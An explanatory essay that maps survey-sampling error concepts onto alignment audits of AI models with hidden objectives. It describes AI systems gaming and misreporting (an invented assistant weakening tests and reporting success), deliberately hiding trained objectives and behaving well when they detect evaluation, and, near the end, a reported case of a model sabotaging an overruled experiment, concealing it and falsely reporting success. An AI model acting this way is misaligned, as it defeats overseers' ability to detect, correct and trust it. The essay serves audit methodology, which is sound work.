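# Sampling frame errors in auditing AI models for hidden objectives

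## What is a sampling frame, and where does an AI audit have one?

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether an AI model has undesired objectives or tendencies. Auditors put the model into a number of situations, usually conversations or simulated tasks, record what it does, and infer how it will behave once people use it. This is an inference from a sample, because the model will encounter far more situations in use than any audit can include. Survey researchers have studied this kind of inference since the first half of the twentieth century and have a detailed vocabulary for the ways it fails.

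A hidden objective is a goal that steers a model's behaviour, that its developers did not intend, and that the model does not disclose when asked. Auditors therefore have to detect it from the model's behaviour. To test how well they can, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 language models, trained one of 14 concerning behaviours into each, and then trained the models not to confess. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many ordinary replies, but others, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, may surface only in specific contexts. An auditor whose test cases never touch on international politics could question a secretly loyal model for weeks without detecting the loyalty.

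### From a population to a number

The total survey error framework lists everything that can make a survey's published figure differ from the truth about the people it describes. Researchers began developing it in the 1940s, according to *The total survey error framework*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, and a widely used version comes from a 2009 textbook by the survey methodologist Robert Groves and colleagues. The framework divides error into bias and variance. If researchers could run the same survey 1,000 times, the bias would be the gap between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the true value, and the variance would be the scatter of the estimates around their average. The mean squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance. A larger sample reduces the variance but often leaves the bias unchanged.

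The 1936 *Literary Digest* poll shows the steps at which bias can enter a survey. The American magazine mailed ballots to about 10 million people, got 2.4 million back, and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 54 percent to 41. Roosevelt won with 61 percent. The section "Representation" in the textbook *Bit by Bit* uses this case to distinguish four groups. The target population is the group researchers want to draw conclusions about, here the voters of 1936. The sampling frame is the list they can sample from, here 10 million names taken mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. The sample is the part of the frame they try to reach, here all of it. The respondents are the people who answer, here the 2.4 million who returned ballots.

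*“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) finds that the magazine's forecast failed mainly because Roosevelt's supporters did not return their ballots. Most accounts instead blame the sampling frame, because the magazine polled people with telephones and cars, which were expensive in 1936. Lusinchi used a Gallup survey from May 1937 that asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. Voters with telephones and cars had also backed Roosevelt, so the mailing list was good enough to predict the winner. The returned ballots were consistent with both explanations, and it took a separate survey to tell which was right. Auditors who have only their own transcripts have much the same problem.

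All of this concerns representation, the step from the respondents to the population. The other part of the framework is measurement, the step from what a respondent answers to what is true of that respondent. Good work on one does not make up for bad work on the other. Few survey organisations estimate every component of the total error. Groves and Lyberg (2010) concede in *Total survey error* that estimating the components is often too burdensome, and they see the framework's lasting value at the design stage, where researchers weigh costs against the various errors. For audits, too, the framework is more useful as a checklist than as a formula.

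### The errors and their counterparts

*Total Survey Error framework*, an online course text, gives the example of a survey of earnings at a firm with ten employees, drawn from an outdated staff list. The list includes two people who have left and omits two new employees. Mean earnings on the list are 1,515, but the true mean is 1,475. The difference of 40 is coverage bias, an error of representation caused by a mismatch between the frame and the target population. Interviewing everyone on the list would not remove it. *Improving Data Quality by Reducing Nonsampling Error*, a chapter on the American Community Survey, says coverage error occurs when some members of the population have no chance of selection, or more than one.

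Sampling error comes from observing only part of the frame. Eight people can be picked from a list of ten in 45 ways, and the mean varies randomly with the pick. A procedure that could never pick Paul, who earns most, would bias the estimate, lowering the expected mean from 1,515 to about 1,439. Nonresponse error arises when the people who are picked but refuse or cannot answer differ from those who do. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Measuring and Reporting Sources of Error in Surveys* (2001), a working paper by US government statisticians, warns that a nonresponse rate alone does not indicate how large the resulting bias is.

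On the measurement side, the committee defines measurement error as the difference between the observed value of a variable and its true value. An employee who misremembers last year's pay introduces this kind of error. Processing error arises later, for instance when a clerk types 15,000 for 1,500. Many lists add specification error, which means measuring something other than what the researcher wants to measure. A researcher who wants to know how happy people are, but asks how satisfied they are with their lives, may get accurate answers to the wrong question.

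| Survey term | Counterpart in an alignment audit |
|---|---|
| Target population | All the situations in which people will use the model |
| Sampling frame | All the situations that the auditors' way of producing test cases could yield |
| Sample | The audit corpus: the prompts and scenarios that they actually run |
| Respondents | The runs that finish and receive a usable label |
| Coverage error | Situations of use that the auditors' method could never yield, or test situations that never arise in use |
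| Sampling error | Chance or preference in which cases the auditors pick from the frame |
| Nonresponse error | Refusals, crashes, time-outs and transcripts that drop out before grading |
| Measurement error | A grader that overlooks a misbehaviour or flags an innocent act; a model that behaves differently because it is under test |
| Processing error | A script that merges, loses or miscounts the labels |
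| Specification error | A count of bad actions that stands in for a goal |

These pairings are an interpretation, since audit papers mostly describe the same problems in other terms. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) lists three weaknesses of the tests that AI companies run before a release. The tests may be too narrow to cover real use, their prompts are a deliberately skewed sample of possible inputs, and models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated. In survey terms, these are coverage, sampling and measurement errors, respectively. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) does borrow from survey research, but its "total evaluation error" concerns the reliability of scores, not coverage.

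Messing's data also include a small case of nonresponse. He put 36 safety prompts to four models, dropped three refusals from the 144 responses and analysed the other 141. Three missing cases hardly matter in a study of how far graders disagree, but they might in an audit, because models are more likely to refuse on sensitive subjects, where auditors most want to see what they do. Since picking cases and losing them often happen together in audits, selection error here means any error from how cases within the frame are picked, dropped or left unanswered.

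A grader is a model or person that labels whether a transcript shows a misbehaviour. It is more useful to count a grader's mistakes as measurement error, even though statisticians call it processing error when a survey clerk puts a written answer into the wrong category. The grader's label is usually the first record of whether any misbehaviour took place, and there is no truer answer on file to compare it with. Processing error then covers only mistakes in how the labels are handled afterwards.

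Audit papers seldom state their sampling frame, so readers have to infer it from how the auditors made their test cases. One tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tried was Petri, an auditing agent that expands seed instructions (short descriptions of a scenario) into full test conversations. They ran it with 106 seed instructions, so the frame was every conversation that Petri could generate from them. Similarly, a surveyor without a list of residents can pick streets from a map and knock on doors, but cannot reach people whose street is missing from the map. The team noted that the default seeds covered a fairly narrow set of scenarios, largely opportunities for high-stakes sabotage.

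Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, are more explicit about their sampling frame. Most of their experiments draw on ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data. They exclude temporary chats, employees' conversations, Enterprise accounts, traffic from the API and the coding product Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. They add that their estimates best represent this filtered traffic. A reader can tell from this description that the frame excludes any misbehaviour that occurs only when a user attaches a spreadsheet.

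### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a company is about to release a coding assistant, and training has given it a hidden objective of getting its work accepted, whether or not the code is correct. (The case and its figures are invented.) In short tasks, the easiest way to get work accepted is to write correct code, so the objective doesn't show in the assistant's behavior. In long sessions on large, old codebases, it sometimes weakens a test that its code fails, then reports success. When asked about its aims, it describes itself as careful. It will weaken tests in 2 percent of customer sessions.

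The auditors write their scenarios from a plan that lists types of task, programming languages and settings. Every scenario uses a small public project and fits into an hour. This plan is their sampling frame, and it excludes a six-hour session on a bank's twenty-year-old payment system. The assistant weakens tests in only 0.5 percent of the sessions the plan allows. Because of this coverage error, the rate the audit can expect to find is three quarters lower than the rate across all sessions, and writing 7,000 scenarios from the same plan would not correct it.

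The team writes 700 scenarios from the plan. The writers prefer tasks with failing tests, which look risky to them, and this selection error raises the number of scenarios in which the assistant would weaken a test to seven, or 1 percent. Then 50 runs, mostly the longest, crash or hit the time limit. Four of the seven bad cases are among them, which leaves three in 650. The grader mistakes two of these for legitimate tidying and flags one. Finally, a script that merges duplicate findings files the flagged case under ordinary bugs, so the auditors report no weakened tests in 650 runs.

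The whole error is the sum of the steps. In percentage points, with rounding:

reported rate − true rate = coverage + sampling + nonresponse + measurement + processing

0 − 2.0 = −1.5 + 0.5 − 0.54 − 0.31 − 0.15

The error terms can be positive or negative, so they can offset each other, as the writers' preference for risky tasks here offsets a third of the coverage error. A plausible total is therefore not evidence that the individual errors are small. Williams and colleagues encountered this problem in their forecasts of misbehaviour, where errors from an imperfect test environment and errors from using an older model's conversations could have opposite signs and partly cancel. The margin of error usually reported with a survey result does not help much either, because it typically reflects only the random part of the sampling term.

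The sum leaves out specification error because it covers only one behaviour, while the company wants to know about a goal. The error enters in the last sentence of the audit report, when "we saw no weakened tests" becomes "we found no sign of a hidden objective". An assistant that wants its work accepted might also play down a known fault in its summary or steer a reviewer away from a weak file, and nobody counted either behaviour. Auditors could also make the opposite mistake and infer a goal from bad behaviour alone. Even if they had caught all seven weakened tests, they would still have had to find out whether the cause was a goal or a clumsy habit from training.

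### Where the analogy is loose

*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) has already adapted the framework to digital traces, the posts, likes and searches that people leave online. One of its running examples is measuring approval of a US president from tweets. Twitter takes the place of the sampling frame, and the omission of voters who don't use it is a coverage error. A search for "Trump" returns tweets about Melania Trump and card games, and misses tweets that say only "the president". Software that labels the mood of each tweet replaces the clerk who codes written survey answers, and introduces errors of its own.

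The fit was not exact. A user who never posts about the president is in effect a nonrespondent, but Sen and colleagues point out that researchers cannot use the data to tell such a user from someone outside the frame. They also had to add errors not found in surveys, such as the effect of a platform's character limit on what people write. The division into representation and measurement still applied, but several of the individual errors needed new definitions. Audits need similar adjustments.

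The largest difference is that nobody has a list of future situations, such as the sessions customers will start next year. The firm's staff list was out of date, but a correct one existed, and comparing the two gave the exact coverage bias. When Jacob Bernoulli proposed in 1703 to predict a living man's risk of early death from past mortality records, Leibniz objected that new illnesses keep appearing, and that experiments on corpses, however many, don't limit what can happen next. Similarly, a frame built from last year's conversations omits new tools and new kinds of customers. The model itself also changes the population, since people ask for different things once they learn what it can do. Survey statisticians measure coverage error with evidence from outside the survey, for instance by matching the frame against an independent list. The nearest equivalent for an audit is to monitor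 the model after its release, which is too late to inform the decision to release it.

A situation is also harder to define as a single unit than a person is. Williams and colleagues sample user messages uniformly, so a conversation with forty messages has forty times the chance of being sampled from as a conversation with one. Their rates are therefore per response. A rate per conversation or per user could be quite different for a misbehaviour that appears mainly in long exchanges. The trace researchers had the same problem with people who tweet a lot.

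Auditors also have an advantage over pollsters because they can question the same model many times. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigating agent 16 times on every model with every set of tools. A model without stored memory doesn't remember earlier interviews as a person would, so auditors can change one detail of a scenario and run it again. Repeated runs reduce random variation and help auditors find causes, but they don't cover anything outside the sampling frame.

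People who answer a survey know they are being studied, and some give inaccurate answers to look good. People who leave digital traces mostly don't know, which is one advantage of such data. A model under audit is somewhere in between, because usually nobody tells it about the audit but it may work this out from the scenario. If a model with a hidden objective recognises the audit, it could behave well in exactly the cases the auditors sample. The measurement error would then be largest for the models they most need to catch.

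### How often, and whether at all

How much some of these errors matter depends on the audit's purpose. Williams and colleagues separate two goals that evaluations usually pursue together: stress-testing a model in situations that would almost never come up in use, and characterising its misbehaviours, including new ones, and how often they occur in use. These goals reflect a distinction that is important for hidden objectives, between estimating a behaviour's prevalence (the share of situations in which it occurs) and establishing that it occurs at all.

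The two aims require different samples. To estimate prevalence, auditors need cases that represent real use, or at least a known chance of selection for each case, so that they can weight the results. To prove existence, they need only one confirmed case, and it helps to look where one is most likely. In the imagined audit, the writers' preference for failing tests biased the estimate by doubling the apparent rate within the frame, from 0.5 to 1 percent. It also helped the search by doubling the expected number of bad cases among the 700 scenarios, from three or four to seven. Random sampling is even less useful for finding rarer behaviours. If something happens in one session in 10,000, a random sample of 700 sessions will contain 0.07 cases of it on average.

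Some published samples are useful for finding misbehaviour but would mislead about how often it occurs. When Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri, they kept only the 50 transcripts that it had scored as most concerning or bizarre. This makes sense for naming a hidden behaviour, but the share of bad transcripts among those 50 is almost useless for estimating how often the model misbehaves. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real user prompts on which models have misbehaved before. Williams and colleagues had to fit a relation between earlier models' scores on these prompts and their real rates of misbehaviour before they could use the scores to forecast GPT-5.4's rate.

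Coverage error damages both estimates and searches, because neither can include a situation outside the frame. An unsuccessful search is also harder to interpret than a low estimate. Auditors can infer that a behaviour absent from the most tempting cases is even rarer in ordinary ones only if they have correctly guessed which cases would tempt this particular model. Scenarios full of leaked passwords and unguarded servers would have looked like a severe test of the coding assistant, but they might have given it no reason to touch a failing test.

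## What can a clean audit rule out?

The imagined audit of the coding assistant found no weakened tests in 650 runs, although the assistant weakens tests in 2 percent of customer sessions. A clean result like this can rule out very frequent misbehaviour, since a model that misbehaved in half of all situations would be very unlikely to pass 650 runs without being caught. Statisticians can calculate how common a behaviour could be and still go undetected, but only for situations the auditors could have sampled. For all other situations, the answer depends on assumptions.

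### The bound from zero findings

Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in a share p of the situations in the sampling frame, and auditors draw n of these situations at random. Each case is free of the misbehaviour with probability 1 − p, so the whole sample is free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as p rises. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which it has fallen to 5 percent:

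(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of 100,000 cases contains no misbehaviour, the 95 percent upper bound on the prevalence of misbehaviour is 3 in 100,000, or 0.003 percent. Statisticians call this calculation, three divided by the sample size, the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* attributes it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The true prevalence may be anywhere from zero to the bound, so the bound is not an estimate of it. Even if the prevalence were at the bound, one such audit in twenty would find no misbehaviour.

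Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to ask how many patients the researchers studied and for how long, but also how thoroughly they looked. For an audit, thoroughness is the sensitivity of the grader. A grader with sensitivity Se flags a share p × Se of the cases instead of p, so the bound becomes

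p ≈ 3/(n × Se)

In the audit of the coding assistant, the grader flagged only one bad case in three. With perfect grading, 650 clean runs would put the upper bound at 0.46 percent, slightly below the assistant's true rate of 0.5 percent in the sessions the auditors' plan allowed. At a sensitivity of one third, the bound rises to 1.4 percent, which is above the true rate for those sessions but still below the 2 percent rate for all customer sessions.

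Graders also raise false alarms. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* gives the full probability that a test comes back positive, p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp), where the specificity Sp is the probability that the test clears a healthy subject. A grader with a specificity of 99.9 percent would flag about 100 of 100,000 innocent transcripts. So when auditors report no findings from a large sample, reviewers have usually examined many flagged transcripts and dismissed them all. If reviewers sometimes dismiss a genuine case, the whole procedure is less sensitive than the grader alone.

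Veterinary epidemiologists have the most experience with this kind of claim, because countries must show that their herds are free of a disease before they can export animals. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal. Epidemiologists therefore choose a "design prevalence" in advance and ask whether the survey can exclude infection at or above that level. The sample-size formulas that *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* collects for this purpose all allow for tests that miss some infections. Auditors could plan the same way. To exclude a behaviour that occurs in one situation in 10,000, using a grader that catches it 60 percent of the time, they would need to test 50,000 random situations.

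Williams and colleagues set a frequency threshold for ruling out new types of misaligned behaviour, which nobody had listed beforehand. This is harder than ruling out a known type. They set the threshold before they examined ChatGPT conversations from the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release. They assumed that there were at most ten new types and that their audit would find any that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They accepted a 5 percent risk of missing any type at the threshold, or 0.5 percent for each of the ten. With about 700,000 sampled responses, this gave a threshold of 0.00286 percent, at which a type would occur 20 times on average. The audit found no new type. For the same sample, the rule of three would have given a bound of about 0.0004 percent, nearly seven times lower, because it assumes that auditors would recognise a single occurrence.

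### The situations outside the frame

Let c be the share of the target population that lies inside the sampling frame. The true prevalence is then a weighted average of the rates inside and outside it:

true prevalence = c × covered rate + (1 − c) × uncovered rate

An audit of the frame can measure only the covered rate. Subtracting the true prevalence from it gives the coverage bias:

coverage bias = (1 − c) × (covered rate − uncovered rate)

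The bias is small if the frame leaves out very little, or if the model behaves much the same in the omitted situations. The coding assistant met neither condition. If the auditors' plan covered 80 percent of customer sessions, the assistant must have weakened tests in 8 percent of the remaining sessions to reach 2 percent overall. The coverage bias is then 0.2 × (0.5 − 8), or −1.5 percentage points.

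A much better audit might have 100,000 random cases, perfect grading, no hits and a frame that covers 99 percent of use. Inside the frame, the upper bound on prevalence is 0.003 percent. The audit contains no evidence about the other 1 percent of use, and the model could misbehave in all of it. The bound on overall prevalence is therefore 0.99 × 0.003 + 0.01 × 100, or about 1 percent, which is more than 300 times the bound inside the frame. *Missing data as data* gives an everyday example. If 99 percent of a city's residents truthfully report no burglary, burglary must be rare there, but nobody can conclude that no burglaries occurred.

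Auditors can get a lower figure by assuming a limit on the rate in uncovered situations. If they assume this rate is at most 100 times the covered bound, or 0.3 percent, the overall bound falls to 0.99 × 0.003 + 0.01 × 0.3, or about 0.006 percent. The next table shows how these figures change when the auditors run fewer or more cases.

| Random cases, no hits | Bound inside the frame | Overall, nothing assumed | Overall, uncovered rate at most 0.3% | Overall, uncovered rate at most 100 times the covered bound |
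|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1.003% | 0.006% | 0.006% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00003% | 1.00003% | 0.003% | 0.00006% |

Without an assumption about the uncovered rate, the overall bound never falls below 1 percent, however many cases the auditors run. With a fixed ceiling on that rate, the bound cannot fall below 0.003 percent. It keeps falling only in the last column, where the assumption gets stronger with every row. After 10 million clean runs, an auditor who relies on the factor of 100 is asserting that the uncovered rate is at most 0.003 percent in situations that nobody has tested.

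Whether a factor of 100 is generous depends on the misbehaviour. A general weakness, such as careless arithmetic, probably occurs at similar rates inside and outside the frame. But a hidden objective, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, can be tied to one subject. If the frame leaves that subject out, the rate may be exactly zero inside the frame and close to 100 percent outside it, and multiplying the inside rate by any factor would still give zero.

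Cases from outside the frame are far more valuable here than more cases from inside it. If the auditors could draw 1,000 random cases from the missing 1 percent and found nothing, the rule of three would bound the rate among those missing cases at 0.3 percent. The overall bound would then fall from 1 percent to 0.006 percent, with slightly less than 95 percent confidence because it combines two bounds. Testing 10 million more cases from the old frame could not achieve this. But auditors rarely know which situations they are missing, or how many. The 99 percent coverage figure is itself a guess, and at 95 percent coverage the overall bound would be 5 percent.

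### Many runs of a few tests

The rule of three also requires n independent draws. Auditors often run a few scenarios many times each, which produces many transcripts from few situations. The same problem arises in capability tests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Evaluators commonly report one number without saying which they mean.

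Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have nearly the same estimate but very different margins of error. The interval for generalized accuracy has to be wider because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. NIST's *New Report* summarizes the agency's tests of 22 language models, in which some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. On puzzles about small tables, the models answered any given question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On a logic task, accuracy differed less between questions, but the answers to each question varied more. Repeated runs would reduce the uncertainty mainly on the logic task, while reducing it on the table puzzles would take more questions.

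The bound that a clean audit puts on misbehaviour depends on whether it covers only the scenarios tested or the wider set that the auditors might have written. Suppose auditors take 106 seed instructions, as many as Sheshadri and colleagues gave to Petri, run each 1,000 times and find no misbehaviour. For those 106 scenarios, the bound on the average rate of misbehaviour is about 0.003 percent. For the wider set, the sample size is only 106 and the bound is almost 3 percent, because up to that share of the unwritten scenarios could trigger the behaviour every time. The second bound also assumes that the 106 are a random draw from the wider set.

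Generalized accuracy still describes only the sampling frame. It covers questions similar to those in the benchmark, and its wider interval accounts for how results might have differed on other such questions. The interval does not account for other kinds of situations, so an audit can report a valid interval for its frame and still have a large coverage bias.

### Large surveys that were badly wrong

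Pollsters can rarely compare their estimates with the true value, but in 2021 several surveys asked people whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19 while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was counting vaccinations. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three of these surveys with the official count in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*. One recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week and by May overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people run by the polling company Ipsos was off by 4 points in mid-May, and its 95 percent intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

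The frames differed in ways that matter for estimating vaccination. The Facebook survey could reach only active Facebook users, and the Census Bureau contacted only households for which it had a phone number or email address, roughly 81 percent of the total. Ipsos recruited by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. The Facebook sample underrepresented adults without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, by nearly 20 percentage points, and the survey's weights did not correct for education. Bradley and colleagues find that the demographic imbalances explain only part of the error.

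To analyse the errors, they use a formula that one of them, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, published in 2018. For a population of N people and a sample of n, it splits the error of a sample average exactly into three factors:

error = data defect correlation × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, which is larger when people's answers differ more. The middle factor depends on the fraction of the population that is sampled. The data defect correlation is the correlation, across the population, between whether a person's answer enters the data and what that answer is. It is zero if vaccinated and unvaccinated people are equally likely to enter the data.

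A tiny correlation can ruin a large survey. With roughly 250 million adults and 250,000 responses, the middle factor is about 32. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is about 0.5 when the population is evenly split, so the error is about 16 times the correlation. A correlation of 0.01, which would count as negligible in most research, produces an error of 16 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. The survey's size also made its published margin of error so narrow that it practically excluded the true value.

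The formula gives an even smaller correlation for an audit. Suppose people will use a model in 10 billion situations, it will misbehave in 1 percent of them, and 100,000 audited cases show no misbehaviour. The middle factor is then about 316 and σ is about 0.1, so a correlation of −0.0003 between misbehaving in a situation and that situation entering the audit accounts for the entire error. This restates the earlier example of a frame with 99 percent coverage. Auditors could not detect a correlation that small by inspecting the audit corpus, and they cannot calculate it before release because they have no equivalent of the official vaccination count.

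Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped design and run the Facebook survey, responded to an earlier version of the analysis in *Big data, big problems*. They agree that their survey overestimated vaccination, but object that the data defect correlation does not account for measurement error. Some people misreport whether they have had a vaccine, and this shifts the survey's average just as a skewed sample does. When both problems are present, a single correlation calculated from the total error does not show how skewed the sample was or what to do about it. Bradley and colleagues describe the quantity as total bias from any source, so the two sides disagree more about how to use it than about how to calculate it.

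An audit can produce the same clean result and the same correlation whether its sampling frame excludes the misbehaviour or its grader misses it. Auditors would fix the first problem by writing new scenarios and the second by improving the grader, so they need evidence that distinguishes the two, such as a check of the grader on transcripts with known misbehaviour.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also argue that a biased survey can be good for purposes other than estimating a level. Their Facebook survey was meant to detect local outbreaks and trends. To rank the US states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did in late March 2021, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people, and by the summer it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000. The ranking improved during the spring even though the data defect correlation was rising, which indicated worse data. By the same reasoning, an audit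 that misses most misbehaviour might still correctly show that a new model is worse than the last one, provided that it misses a similar share in both. That share may not stay stable, since the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. It could also change if the new model has a new hidden objective and misbehaves mainly in situations that the old frame leaves out.

### Extrapolating to rarer events

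Even with full coverage and a perfect grader, a random sample will usually miss the rarest failures. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and a deployment simulation tests an unreleased model by replaying the openings of 1 million real past conversations. The probability that the sample contains no such failure is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90 percent. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one would require 30 million conversations. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten of these failures daily.

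Auditors can learn more by estimating each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer than by only counting the harmful answers they see. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next word, but 74 percent got at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each. Many prompts that look safe in an audit therefore have a small but measurable probability of failure.

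*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the prompt produces the behaviour, to forecast what will happen with many more prompts than were tested. Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the forecast depends on how the highest value grows as the number of prompts increases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor whenever n grows tenfold, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds.

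Suppose, using invented figures, that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its size. If it shrinks by the same factor at each further tenfold step, it will be about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour in about 1.7 percent of attempts, although it never appeared in the test. In practice, Jones and colleagues transform the elicitation probabilities so that the pattern becomes a straight line, fit the line to the ten highest values and extend it.

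The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasting from at most 1,000 prompts to as many as 90,000. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. Low forecasts are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in for the many ways a model could give the same instructions.

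In another experiment, closer to the concerns of an alignment audit, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They note that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it acts freely.

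All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution, which means that c in the coverage formula is 1. Jones and colleagues state that they study only a change in the number of prompts, and that users may put models to new uses and attackers may adapt. The same-distribution assumption is weakest for a hidden objective that depends on a specific trigger. If no test prompt comes near the trigger, the ten highest values do not reflect it, and the fitted line extends the wrong tail. The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues studied were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test, so extending the forecasts to billions of prompts is itself an extrapolation.

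Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling to measure the individual probabilities more efficiently. They alter a model's internal activations to make it less safe, collect its answers and correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

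Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 percent. A clean result on one wording is therefore weak evidence about another wording. Their forecasts of the worst case among unseen requests were accurate, but they had randomly split one set of reworded requests into a test part and a "deployment" part, which guarantees that the two share a distribution.

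Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. They adjust the model's weights until the event becomes common, then correct for the adjustment. They used two small models, of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and a fixed input. They warn that an altered model may favour a few easily found routes to the event and neglect others, which makes the estimates unreliable. This resembles a coverage error among the model's possible answers. Their method also requires defining the event in advance, but auditors looking for a hidden objective often don't know which behaviour to define.

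*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers. The researchers generate prompts from random numbers, using the vocabulary of a separate language model, so that every prompt has a known probability. They then estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. If one prompt in ten leads to a long answer, one in ten of those to a very long answer, and one in ten of those to an extremely long one, the last event has a probability of one in 1,000, but no stage requires the researchers to observe anything rarer than one in ten. They could make these estimates with as few as 200 queries. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and Eshra and colleagues caution that they should be read as reference measures for comparing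 models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

Williams and colleagues suggest that future deployment simulations could deliberately oversample risky conversations and correct for this with weights. They add that even this would fail if a new model has abilities its predecessor lacked and the openings of old conversations don't prompt it to use them.

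## Which situations do audit corpora leave out?

Auditors who don't sample real conversations have to invent their test cases, so the sampling frame contains only situations that they think of or that a model generates for them. How they invent the cases largely determines which situations they miss.

### Benchmarks, written scenarios and seeds

The simplest audit corpus is a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts that every model receives in the same words. This makes scores easy to compare, but auditors can sample only the listed prompts. For *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), trained coders rated 16 benchmarks on eight features of real use, such as remembering earlier turns or adapting to a particular user. No benchmark scored whether an answer helps the user check it, and only one scored adaptation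 to the user. Building a benchmark from real data doesn't necessarily help. WildBench draws on over a million logged conversations but scores single responses, so it can't detect a model that goes wrong gradually.

Auditors looking for serious misbehaviour often write scenarios by hand. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) imagined situations where an AI agent could do harm, wrote them up as simulated workplaces, ran several models in them and read the transcripts. In one scenario, an agent at a fictional AI project objects to an experiment that would remove a model's representations of introspection. The project lead overrules it, and the experiment is due to start that evening. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. In one of those 11, it replaced a key file with zeros and reported that the job had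 completed successfully. Of 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one of its 20 runs.

Gemini's sabotage rate in those 20 runs is an estimate for this experiment, and its rate across experiments in general may be very different. The team had revised the scenario mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. It cautions that a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found a version of the scenario in which that model would sabotage the experiment.

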